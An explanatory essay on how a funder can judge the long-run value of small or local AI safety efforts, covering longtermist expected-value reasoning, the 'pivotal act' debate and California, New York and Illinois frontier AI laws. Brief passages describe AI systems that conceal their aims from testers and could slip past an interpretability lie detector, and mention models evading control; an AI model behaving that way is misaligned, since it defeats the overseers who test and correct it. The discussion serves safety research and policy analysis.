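# Judging whether a small or local AI safety effort matters for the long run

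## What the question means

A funder has one grant left and two applications for it, both labeled "AI safety". A legal scholar wants to find out whether the manufacturer, the employer or the firm that wrote the control software is liable when a factory machine injures a worker. A group of researchers wants to keep AI systems far more capable than people from causing a catastrophe. The scholar will almost certainly finish her study, and courts in her country may use it, while the researchers may end up with nothing.

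A local effort is a policy, research project or campaign whose direct effects fall on one place, one organisation or one narrow technical problem. The liability study is a local effort, as are state laws and election campaigns. People who fund or vote on such efforts sometimes justify them by their long-run effect. A long-run effect is a change in how well the world goes over centuries or longer, including a change in the probability that humanity suffers a catastrophe it cannot recover from. Judging whether a local effort's long-run effect justifies the resources spent on it requires a few terms from decision theory and moral philosophy.

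### Basic terms

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives, the same as a project certain to save five. A funder can use expected value to compare a safe project with a risky one if she can supply the probabilities.

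The counterfactual is what would have happened without the effort. If another foundation would have paid for the liability study a year later, the grant only makes the study happen a year sooner.

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. A factory accident is not one, even if it kills many people. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level, with no technological civilisation ever returning. A totalitarian regime with advanced technology might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Humanity would survive in both cases but lose most of the value of its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI, using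 "extinction risk" only for the biological end of the species and "existential risk" for any outcome that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's potential.

A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. Here it measures changes in the probability of existential catastrophe, so a fall from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent is one basis point. Estimates in basis points look more exact than they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so each published figure is one person's judgement about things like the pace of development and the competence of governments. A funder who estimates that a project lowers the risk by half a basis point has subtracted one such judgement from another.

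Longtermism is the view that, at least in many important decisions, what we ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. Some longtermists hold a milder version, which *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. This version leaves room for other priorities.

### The case for longtermism

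*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) presents the argument that most of the debate depends on. The argument's two premises are that the future may hold an enormous number of people, and that people alive today can foreseeably change that future because some conditions tend to last once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. Rule by an artificial superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, could be another. An action that makes the world more likely to enter a better lasting condition instead of a worse one keeps its value for as long as that condition lasts.

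They put the expected number of future lives at 10²⁴ or more, and also use a restricted figure of 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion), which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, well under the 1 to 10 per cent they take from expert judgement. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 per cent of that risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. On the restricted figure, every $100 spent this way does at least as much good as saving 100 lives. Their benchmark for good done in the near future is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Even on the smaller estimate of future lives, then, AI safety spending does at least 4,000 times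 as much good per dollar as bednets.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard evidence supports the two assumptions about AI. They also give inputs for which the argument fails. If the future holds only 10¹⁴ lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that chance, then $100 saves a thousandth of a life, which is less than it would save if spent on bednets. They consider this combination unreasonable but grant that the issue is contentious.

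Many people reject the conclusion. Some apply a positive rate of pure time preference, which means they count a benefit for less merely because it comes later, and even a modest rate defeats the argument. Others doubt that extinction would be so great a loss. On some views in population ethics, a happy person who never comes to exist has lost nothing. Greaves lists further grounds for doubt, including the priority some philosophers give to reducing suffering and the harm humans do to other species. Greaves and MacAskill reply that instead of causing extinction, an AI catastrophe could leave a vast population living badly, which nearly every moral view counts as a loss.

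Other critics question the factual claims about AI. Many longtermists name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century, so *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that doubts about AI catastrophe weaken the case for longtermism itself and make work on poverty or global health relatively more attractive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, records five speakers who consider threats such as climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens more serious than an AI takeover.

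Supporters of longtermism also mostly defend it for particular decisions. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) write that the standard case rests on a few risks and a few choices. The estimate of a tenth of a basis point per $1 billion is for carefully targeted spending on superintelligent AI, so the funder can't assume it applies to the liability study just because both are called AI safety.

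### Local actions with worldwide effects

An action that is small in scope, such as a state law or a single paper, can still have wide effects. In 1996 NASA, one agency of one government, began a survey of asteroids that might strike the Earth. By 2012 the survey had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. An asteroid large enough to end civilisation would do so everywhere, so any protection the survey provided extended to everyone. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each $100 spent. On their restricted figure for future lives, that comes to 0.05 lives per $100, twice the rate of bednets. The estimate depends on guesses that the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across would carry a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance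 by a twentieth.

Very large actions can also have surprisingly small lasting effects. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, gives the example of the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam. Half a century later, economists compared the most and least heavily bombed areas and found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. These measures do not count the people killed, and they cannot rule out other lasting effects. But anyone in 1945 who predicted those cities' economic future from the scale of the bombing would have been wrong.

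An effort's long-run importance depends on whether it could lead to a lasting change and how likely that is. The liability study's focus on one country's courts therefore doesn't settle whether it matters. If the scholar promoted the study in fifty countries but nobody remembered it ten years later, the promotion would add little to its importance.

### Three readings of "no effect"

A critic of the liability study might say that it has no effect on important long-term goals. The critic could mean that the effect is exactly zero, that it is too small to matter compared with the alternatives, or that nobody knows what the effect is.

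The critic's "exactly zero" is better understood as a claim about expected value: the study makes a good long-run outcome no more likely than a bad one. As a forecast of what will actually happen, "exactly zero" is almost certainly false of any action. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road. This slightly changes which people are later born, and through them it happens to bring about a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. Refusing to help could have had the same result by an equally unpredictable route. For trivial everyday choices, Greaves and MacAskill find it plausible that such unforeseeable effects cancel out when comparing the options' expected values.

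Suppose that he is right and that only long-term goals count. Then the question is trivial. The study has an expected value of zero, and the money could go to something with a positive expected value, so the funder should decline. She can conclude this from the two suppositions alone, without knowing anything about factories, courts or AI.

The reading "too small to matter" leads to a real dispute, as some invented numbers show. If the grant is $1 million, spending it on AI safety at Greaves and MacAskill's rate lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸. If the liability study has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing AI law in a way that lowers the same probability by one in a million, its expected reduction is 10⁻⁹. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the study would save 100,000 lives in expectation, while spending the grant at Greaves and MacAskill's rate would save a million.

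A funder who saw only the figure of a hundred thousand lives would fund the study and forgo the alternative, which would save ten times as many. When the stakes are this large, almost any project whose advocates can link it to catastrophe will show an impressive expected value, so the figure means little until she compares it with what else the money could do. That comparison is also sensitive to the study's estimated chance of changing the law. If the chance were one in fifty, the study would beat the alternative two to one. Two careful people with the same moral outlook could disagree by that much because they judge the law and politics differently.

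"Unknown" differs from both. A ruling that makes firms pay for injuries might lead them to test their machines more carefully, or to develop them where courts are weak. If the funder has reason to think these results equally likely and equally large, they cancel and the expected effect is zero. Often she has no such reason and cannot defend any probabilities, a condition philosophers call cluelessness. They disagree about how much this should trouble her. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to insist that money for AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Thorstad argues more generally that where evidence about the far future is thin, estimates should stay close to symmetrical between good and bad, which removes much of the expected effect.

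The remaining assumption is that only long-term goals count. A worker who loses a hand and cannot find out whom to sue has a problem now, and the study might help her whatever its long-run effect. Longtermists can accept this. Greaves and MacAskill state that their claims are comparative, and that near-future benefits are not small in absolute terms. A longtermist and someone who rejects longtermism may therefore agree on every estimate and still disagree about funding the study. The longtermist can think it good but refuse to fund it, while the other can gladly fund it even if its expected long-run effect is zero.

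### Why it matters now, and the order of the checks

Funders and legislators currently have to make such choices on poor evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. In July, the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), warned that capabilities, deployment and revenues were rising faster than the ability to measure and manage risks. It added that AI behaviour that undermines human control had become a major obstacle to safety testing in practice. Its priorities range from users' mental health to loss of control over AI development, and a funder with one grant still has to choose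 among them.

She can first ask whether the effort bears on a problem that decides how advanced AI turns out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for this test, meaning an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. If the effort is a local law, she traces how it could change conduct elsewhere. She then estimates how long the effect would last and how much of that duration is due to the effort, and asks what would have happened without it. She uses those answers to try to put a number on the effort's value. A single congressional primary is a good test case for this step. If she doesn't know whether the effect would be good or bad, or if its probability is tiny, she decides how much to rely on the number. If the effort turns out to have no meaningful long-run effect, she asks whether it is still worth pursuing.

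## Checking whether the effort bears on a problem that decides the outcome

An effort can be useful and well run without affecting how advanced AI turns out. Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act is meant to separate such efforts from those that could decide the outcome.

### The definition and its history

The idea comes from *Pivotal act*, a page Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 for Arbital, a reference website on AI alignment, the problem of building AI that pursues the goals its makers intend. The page originally used "pivotal" for both good and bad events, including an AI destroying humanity. In November 2021 another researcher narrowed the definition with Yudkowsky's agreement, because people who asked how hard a pivotal act would be wanted to know about saving the world, and destroying it looked far easier. The term now covers only good events that "upset the current gameboard", meaning they settle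 a win or drastically raise the probability of one. Yudkowsky uses "astronomically significant" for the wider class that also includes existential catastrophes.

He calls the term "guarded" because he expects people to stretch it. When a critic shows that a supposedly vital project matters less than it seemed, its proposer may answer that it could still be relevant through some further chain of events. Almost any project is relevant to the far future in that sense, so a term that covered them all would not help a funder choose. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complains that people had begun to stretch the term anyway, using it for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades.

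### What passes and what fails

The choice between the liability study and research on highly capable AI follows an example on Arbital, which also includes a second paper that its author could be sure of finishing, on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic cars. Yudkowsky grants that crushed workers and lost jobs are bad. He objects to an argument an applicant might make for the trucking paper, that unemployment could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile to each other and an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step is possible, but possibly affecting the outcome is much less than deciding it.

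Impressive technology can also fail to change the outcome. Suppose researchers don't trust a powerful AI and confine it so tightly that it can only write proofs of theorems they chose in advance, using the standard axioms of mathematics. A simple program checks each proof and then deletes it, so the researchers learn only that the theorem is provable. Yudkowsky knows of no theorem whose provability would save the world. This theorem-proving oracle might speed up mathematics, which helps alignment research, but developers elsewhere would carry on under the same conditions. He says that if somebody found a clever use for the oracle that did change those conditions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, would make it a high priority.

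In his example of a success, a limited AI builds a device for scanning human brains, and its operators use the device to copy fifty researchers onto computers that run them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would have 10,000 years to work in one calendar year. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but Arbital counts the event as pivotal because the same fifty people would otherwise be racing rival developers with no time to check their work.

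An event can kill many people without being an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky gives the example of robotic cars all malfunctioning at once and running down pedestrians, because humanity would recover. He also says that curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not be astronomically significant. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

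### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Each ace is a superintelligence, red if the result is good and black if it is catastrophic. The other cards are lesser AI systems, such as chess programs and stock-trading software. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it.

For example, in a shuffled deck of one red ace, nine black aces and forty ordinary cards, the chance that the first ace is red is one in ten. Shuffling in another forty ordinary cards delays the first ace from about the fifth card, on average, to about the eighth. The chance that it is red is still one in ten, because the ordinary cards don't affect the order of the aces.

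Arbital uses the deck to answer people who think general AI is unlikely because customers want voice assistants instead. However many voice assistants companies sell, the research behind them will continue and lead to more powerful systems. A card that slows the dealing by 1 per cent, or makes some ordinary cards safer, leaves the game unchanged. A card that changed the aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, and Yudkowsky gives the uploaded researchers as an example. A joker that permanently kept aces from appearing would be astronomically significant but not necessarily good, because humanity would lose the red aces too.

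This reasoning assumes that work on ordinary problems doesn't affect the problems that decide the outcome. A court ruling about factory machines addresses an ordinary problem. If it also shaped the law under which companies later build superintelligence, it could change how a decisive problem turns out, but the legal scholar would need to give reasons for expecting that.

Delay can matter for a similar reason. A commenter on Raemon's post points out that a delay can be pivotal if people have a way to use the time. If a second plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after highly capable AI arrives, then six years of protection are enough. Supporters of a law that slows AI development therefore need to explain what people will do with the extra time.

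### Inputs to a large pool

According to Arbital, many strained arguments for a project's importance include a step in which the project adds to a large pool of good things that has many other inputs. The theorem-proving oracle would add to mathematics. Finding new jobs for truck drivers would add to world economic growth, as would thousands of other policies and inventions. Neither contribution is likely to change the outcome much. The uploaded researchers are different because no uploads would exist without the AI.

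Yudkowsky worries that arguments based on pools allow a bait and switch in grant-making. An applicant makes "AI safety" sound important by describing a superintelligence that destroys humanity, then asks for money to study something that feeds one of these pools. This can happen without dishonesty. Many people are afraid to take on a problem like describing a self-modifying AI with provably stable goals, because they can't be sure of making any progress, whereas they can safely promise a paper on robotic cars. If funders accept arguments that rely on pools as vague as "friendliness of nations toward each other", they will mostly pay for standard research, some of which universities would have done anyway.

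The applicant could answer that the hard problem may be too hard. Yudkowsky replies that this wouldn't justify the robotic-cars paper. The paper makes sense only if no neglected and tractable project would do more for the outcome with the same resources.

His argument about pools shows that one input seldom decides the outcome, but an input can have a high expected value without deciding anything. Suppose that doubling the world's mathematical output would raise the chance of a good long-run outcome by one percentage point, that smaller increases have proportionate effects, and that the oracle adds a thousandth to that output. The oracle would then raise the chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is about what Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion of carefully targeted spending. On these invented numbers, an oracle that cost $100 million would be an excellent purchase.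 The funder should therefore ask how much influence the pool has and what share of it the effort supplies. She can reject the trucking paper if either figure is tiny, but not merely because other inputs exist.

### "Highly desirable, but not pivotal"

A remark on Arbital also supports the conclusion that an effort can fail the test for pivotal acts and still be among the best things anyone could fund. Yudkowsky writes that a card which raised the probability of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal", since it would not change the nature of the game. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, that much safety could cost as much as $1 trillion, and on their restricted figure of 10¹⁴ future lives it would save a trillion lives in expectation.

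The remark also reveals a tension in the definition. In expected value, a rise of one percentage point is a large positive difference a billion years later, and it falls short of the definition only because it doesn't upset the gameboard. A funder who treats upsetting the gameboard as a minimum standard will turn down projects that Yudkowsky himself would welcome.

He writes that people would not need qualitative reasoning about what is pivotal if they could put solid numbers on each project's contribution, but he doubts that they can. He proposes the test for a narrower purpose, which is to help a funder decide where to start looking and to make her suspicious of applicants who can point only to an effect greater than zero. When she has a credible estimate of a project's contribution, even a rough one, it should count for more than whether the project is labeled pivotal.

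### One decisive act or many small changes

Some researchers think the concept does more harm than good. In the discussion of Raemon's post, a commenter argues that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and pushes people to invent heroic plans. The commenter calls it a "wrong-way reduction", meaning that it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Here the messy problem is reducing the risk from AI, and the tidy one is identifying a single act that removes the risk, though there may be no such act. The commenter compares this to nuclear power, where heroic firefighters might save a failing reactor, but most of a reactor's safety comes from many layers of defence that stop one failure from causing the next.

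A single layer of protection can matter a lot. If a plant has four independent safeguards and each fails one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000, and removing any one of them makes disaster ten times as likely. Safeguards against an AI may not be independent, though, because an AI that can get around one might well get around the rest.

Rob Bensinger, who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, replies that AI more capable than people destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from the world of 2022 to a good future without deliberate major actions. He distrusts general rules about complex systems because anyone relying on them would get no warning if AI were the exception. The commenter answers that developers may come to want alignment for commercial reasons, since aligned systems perform better, and that such forces could become strong enough without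 any event that looks decisive at the time. Raemon is unsure whether a plan has to be all-or-nothing, but says many vague plans sound helpful and would not get the world out of danger even if people carried out all of them.

They disagree about whether small changes add up, and no past event resembles the arrival of superintelligence closely enough to settle it. But both see value in asking what safe end a plan implies. The legal scholar could reasonably be asked this too. She would have to describe a situation in which the danger has passed and explain how her study would help reach it.

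Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes a different complaint in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He criticises the plan that the first company to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, should use it to shut down every rival project by force. He argues that merely intending to do this causes damage years in advance. Other organisations would refuse to cooperate with the company, its own staff would grow suspicious of one another, and rivals who feared sabotage would race harder. He also thinks the plan rests on the false assumption that the company must do everything itself. It could instead demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to bring in regulation.

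The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists had shown how frightening it could be. He later conceded that he should lose some credit for this reply, because governments had since moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, though they had not banned it. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, because that ought to be far easier.

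In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch separates the change humanity needs from the way it comes about. Several states and companies could each carry out part of the change, in what he calls a pivotal process. He imagines a much more secure internet with devices that physically disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One group might design the devices while others install them in their own territory. Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused.

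Critch's distinction matters for local efforts because no state law could be a pivotal act, but one might be part of a pivotal process. "Part of a pivotal process" can become as loose a standard as "relevant". The funder can tighten it by asking the applicant to name the process, the other parts it needs and who is working on them. If the applicant can't name the other parts, or nobody is working on them, the case for the effort is much weaker.

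### Which long-run goal the effort should serve

In Yudkowsky's card analogy, every outcome is either very good or very bad. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule suits this picture. Under the rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An effort that doesn't change this probability has no value under this rule, however much it might improve the world that survives.

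In 2025 William MacAskill, Greaves's co-author on strong longtermism, challenged this priority in the essay series *Better Futures*. According to Brobin's (2026) *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be worth about as much as ensuring survival. He also argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target, so humanity could easily survive without reaching it.

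MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, trace Bostrom's rule to an assumption they call Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless, and that nothing we do can move the outcome in between. One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation would eventually converge on the best way to live. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. They also think different groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. If some groups use their share well and others don't, the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the best possible, and a slight change in who controls what would change that total slightly.

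They divide the value of an action into two parts:

impact = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe without and with the action. V₀ and V₁ are the corresponding expected values of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe, on a scale where catastrophe is zero. The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe.

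In their example, small terrorist groups could use engineered germs to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent worse for as long as it lasted. If V₀ is 100 and we set aside other risks, the first term is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. The world government would make the future worse by 4 points overall, yet following Bostrom's rule would mean choosing it.

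The choice of goal can reverse the verdict on a small effort. MacAskill and Assadi suggest adding clauses to major treaties, including treaties on resources in space, that force governments to reauthorise them. Suppose a campaign for one such clause has no effect on the chance of catastrophe but has one chance in 10,000 of making the surviving future 1 per cent better. Under Bostrom's rule, the campaign is worth nothing. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 per cent, the second term comes to 0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × V₀, or slightly less than a millionth of V₀. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by about a hundredth of a basis point would have the same benefit, and would cost about $90 million at Greaves and MacAskill's rate. Conversely, a law that put all advanced AI under a single agency might lower the risk of catastrophe and still do harm on balance, for the same reason as the world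 government.

*Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, proposes that longtermists turn to "grand challenges", which it defines as events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. These challenges include the legal treatment of digital beings and the values that developers program into early AI systems. The threshold applies to the whole challenge, so people running a project that contributes to one still have to show how much the project adds.

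Some readers of *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum were not persuaded. One argued that because Bostrom himself described Maxipok as at best "a rule of thumb", it can't be false, and critics need to show that another rule is a better guide. The same reader defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lasting arrangements that lead away from the best futures would lose more than 90 per cent of the value and so already count as existential catastrophes. Another reader thought that Bostrom's rule makes agreement easier, because the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

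The formula counts both kinds of benefit, so a funder does not have to choose one goal in advance. But she has a practical reason to look harder at efforts of the second kind, because a campaign to shape the values of the future may provoke opponents who would have joined a campaign to prevent a catastrophe.

The wider goal does little to strengthen the case for the liability study. Even for someone who rejects Dichotomy, deciding who pays for a factory injury would not obviously shape the far future. A study of whether AI systems can own property or bring lawsuits would have a stronger case, because it addresses the early legal framework for digital beings.

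### Hidden failure

A project can address the right problem and still achieve nothing. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Luc Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) calls a project a "hidden failure" if it has no positive impact and the people running it don't notice. This can happen because they chose the wrong problem, chose the wrong solution or executed it poorly. The paper describes impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. A team can observe adoption fairly easily by counting users, citations and grants, but effectiveness is hard to observe, especially when the aim is to prevent something that has never happened.

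Suppose a researcher wants to build a lie detector for AI. Her program would examine the internal calculations of a language model, a system trained to produce text, and flag answers that contradict the model's internal information. A funder can start with the problem the project addresses, which is important if AI systems that conceal their aims from their testers are a likely route to catastrophe. Brinkman and colleagues contrast this with research on AI fairness, because they think the core risk is AI with the wrong goals. Someone who accepts MacAskill and Assadi's wider goal might judge some fairness research more favorably, since it may affect which values developers build into early systems.

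The solution is harder to judge. Suppose the researcher tests her detector on models she has instructed to lie, and it catches nearly all of them. A more capable system that had learned to deceive during training might store the relevant information differently, and the detector would miss it. Her results would be new and publishable either way. Brinkman and colleagues warn that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models, can be technically novel without helping at all. Poor execution is easier to spot. The detector might raise so many false alarms that engineers switch it off, or run too slowly for everyday use.

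Suppose that four of the five leading AI companies adopt the detector, and that at each of them it would stop 2 per cent of the dangerous releases that other checks miss. If such releases are spread evenly among the five, the detector stops 0.8 × 0.02, or 1.6 per cent, of the total. If it fails on the systems that matter, its effectiveness is zero and so is the product, however many companies adopt it. The companies might also trust the detector enough to drop a better check. Its effectiveness would then be negative, and each additional company that adopted it would increase the harm. Before paying to spread the detector, the funder could pay a separate team to train models that deceive without setting it off.

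## Tracing how a local law could change conduct worldwide

Adoption and effectiveness matter for laws as well as research. A state can compel adoption inside its borders, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm live elsewhere. If an advocacy group asks the funder to pay for a campaign for a state AI safety law, arguing that the law would make the whole world safer, the group has to explain how the law would change what people do outside the state.

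A local law can change conduct worldwide in four main ways. Firms may follow one standard everywhere because separate versions cost more. Other legislatures may copy the text. These first two are forms of diffusion, the spread of a local rule or practice to other places. The law may also produce information that people anywhere can use, such as reports of dangerous incidents, or set a precedent for national law.

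### When firms apply one standard everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the European Union exports its rules to the rest of the world without needing other countries' cooperation. In a well-known example, the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, led companies to change products they sold outside Europe.

In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gives five conditions for a local law to change conduct worldwide. The place making the law needs a consumer market so large that companies can't afford to leave it, capable regulators, and the political will to make strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, rather than capital, which investors can take elsewhere when regulation becomes a burden. Finally, companies must prefer uniform conduct to following a different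 rule in each market. Bradford calls this condition "non-divisibility" and says it matters most in her theory. Sometimes the reason is legal, since two global companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. In other cases, splitting a product is technically difficult or too expensive, or the company wants one reputation worldwide.

A hypothetical company earns $500 million a year in profit from customers in one state, and a new rule there would cost it $20 million a year to follow, so it stays in the state. Following the rule everywhere else would cost another $30 million, while maintaining a separate version for the rest of the world would cost $50 million, so the company follows the rule everywhere. But if the separate version needed only a different opening message, at a cost of $1 million, the company would follow the rule only in that state.

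Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of these conditions to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They expected companies to follow some of its requirements in other markets too, especially the rules on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity, because meeting these could mean changing a system early in its development. They thought companies were less likely to extend labels telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, since a company can add these for Europeans alone. Bans also seemed unlikely to spread this way, since a company can comply by withdrawing the product from Europe.

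They also suggested that Californian AI rules might shape American federal law, which they called a "California Effect". They thought EU rules were unlikely to reach federal law directly but might influence some states. At least one state bill has since drawn on the EU's AI Act. Introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, it offered developers a way to comply by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the Act. Most copying among American states, however, has started with California's rules.

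### What the three state laws require

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. He then convened a group of experts, and the legislature based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

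According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or other serious crime, or a model evading control. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

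Under SB 53, each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer can loosen its thresholds later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law's effect on catastrophic risk therefore depends heavily on what developers choose to promise.

New York and Illinois followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and SB 315.

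| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

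### What other states copied

The shared wording is strong evidence of copying. California's legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency, "but" that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The final text from the New York State Senate has nearly the same sentence, with "and" in place of "but". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the Illinois Senate passed, defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" almost word for word as California does.

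Copying didn't always make the rules stricter. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that City & State New York (2025) called nearly verbatim SB 53, the California law, which has no such prohibition. According to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, her opening offer would have cut the maximum penalties from $10–30 million to $1 million and extended the reporting deadline from 72 hours to California's 15 days. The bill's sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline but lost on penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that these are capped at $1 million per violation.

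Siegmann and Anderljung describe how the first route can lead other governments to copy a law. A company that already obeys a strict rule may lobby them to adopt it, so that its local competitors bear the same costs. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists for AI companies asked New York to adopt California's rule, arguing that the industry needed uniform state laws. But New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, so uniformity meant weakening it. This is a possible drawback of campaigning for a model law, because the first state to pass a mild law gives opponents elsewhere a respectable text to propose instead of a strong one.

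A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law dropped the requirement. Illinois put audits into SB 315 and set them to begin in 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer complied with the law and the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

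A copied law can also have little effect in the places that adopt it. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but Siegmann and Anderljung note that it led to little litigation in the EU itself. If the legal scholar from the earlier example tells the funder that other countries would copy her proposal on factory machines, the funder should also ask how many injured workers would use it.

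### Whether developers changed their practice

Some of SB 53's duties are hard to confine to California. Anyone anywhere can read a framework on a public website, and a risk assessment concerns the model itself, wherever its users live. Other duties, such as incident reporting, are easy to confine, because a company can send a report to California's Office of Emergency Services and tell no other government.

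The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), claims that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers will offer the same models in those states and across the country. This is a sensible prediction, but it is not evidence that any company has changed how it builds or tests models. The firm's reasoning also applies better to publishing a framework than to reporting an incident.

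California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already begun to publish such frameworks voluntarily, though not all gave consistent or sufficient information. SB 53, a 2025 law, can't be credited with a framework that a company published in 2024 and still follows in 2026. It may still have made a difference by turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty and by prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk. To show that it did, someone would need to find a test, a security measure or a delayed release that a developer adopted because of the law, and then find the same change outside California.

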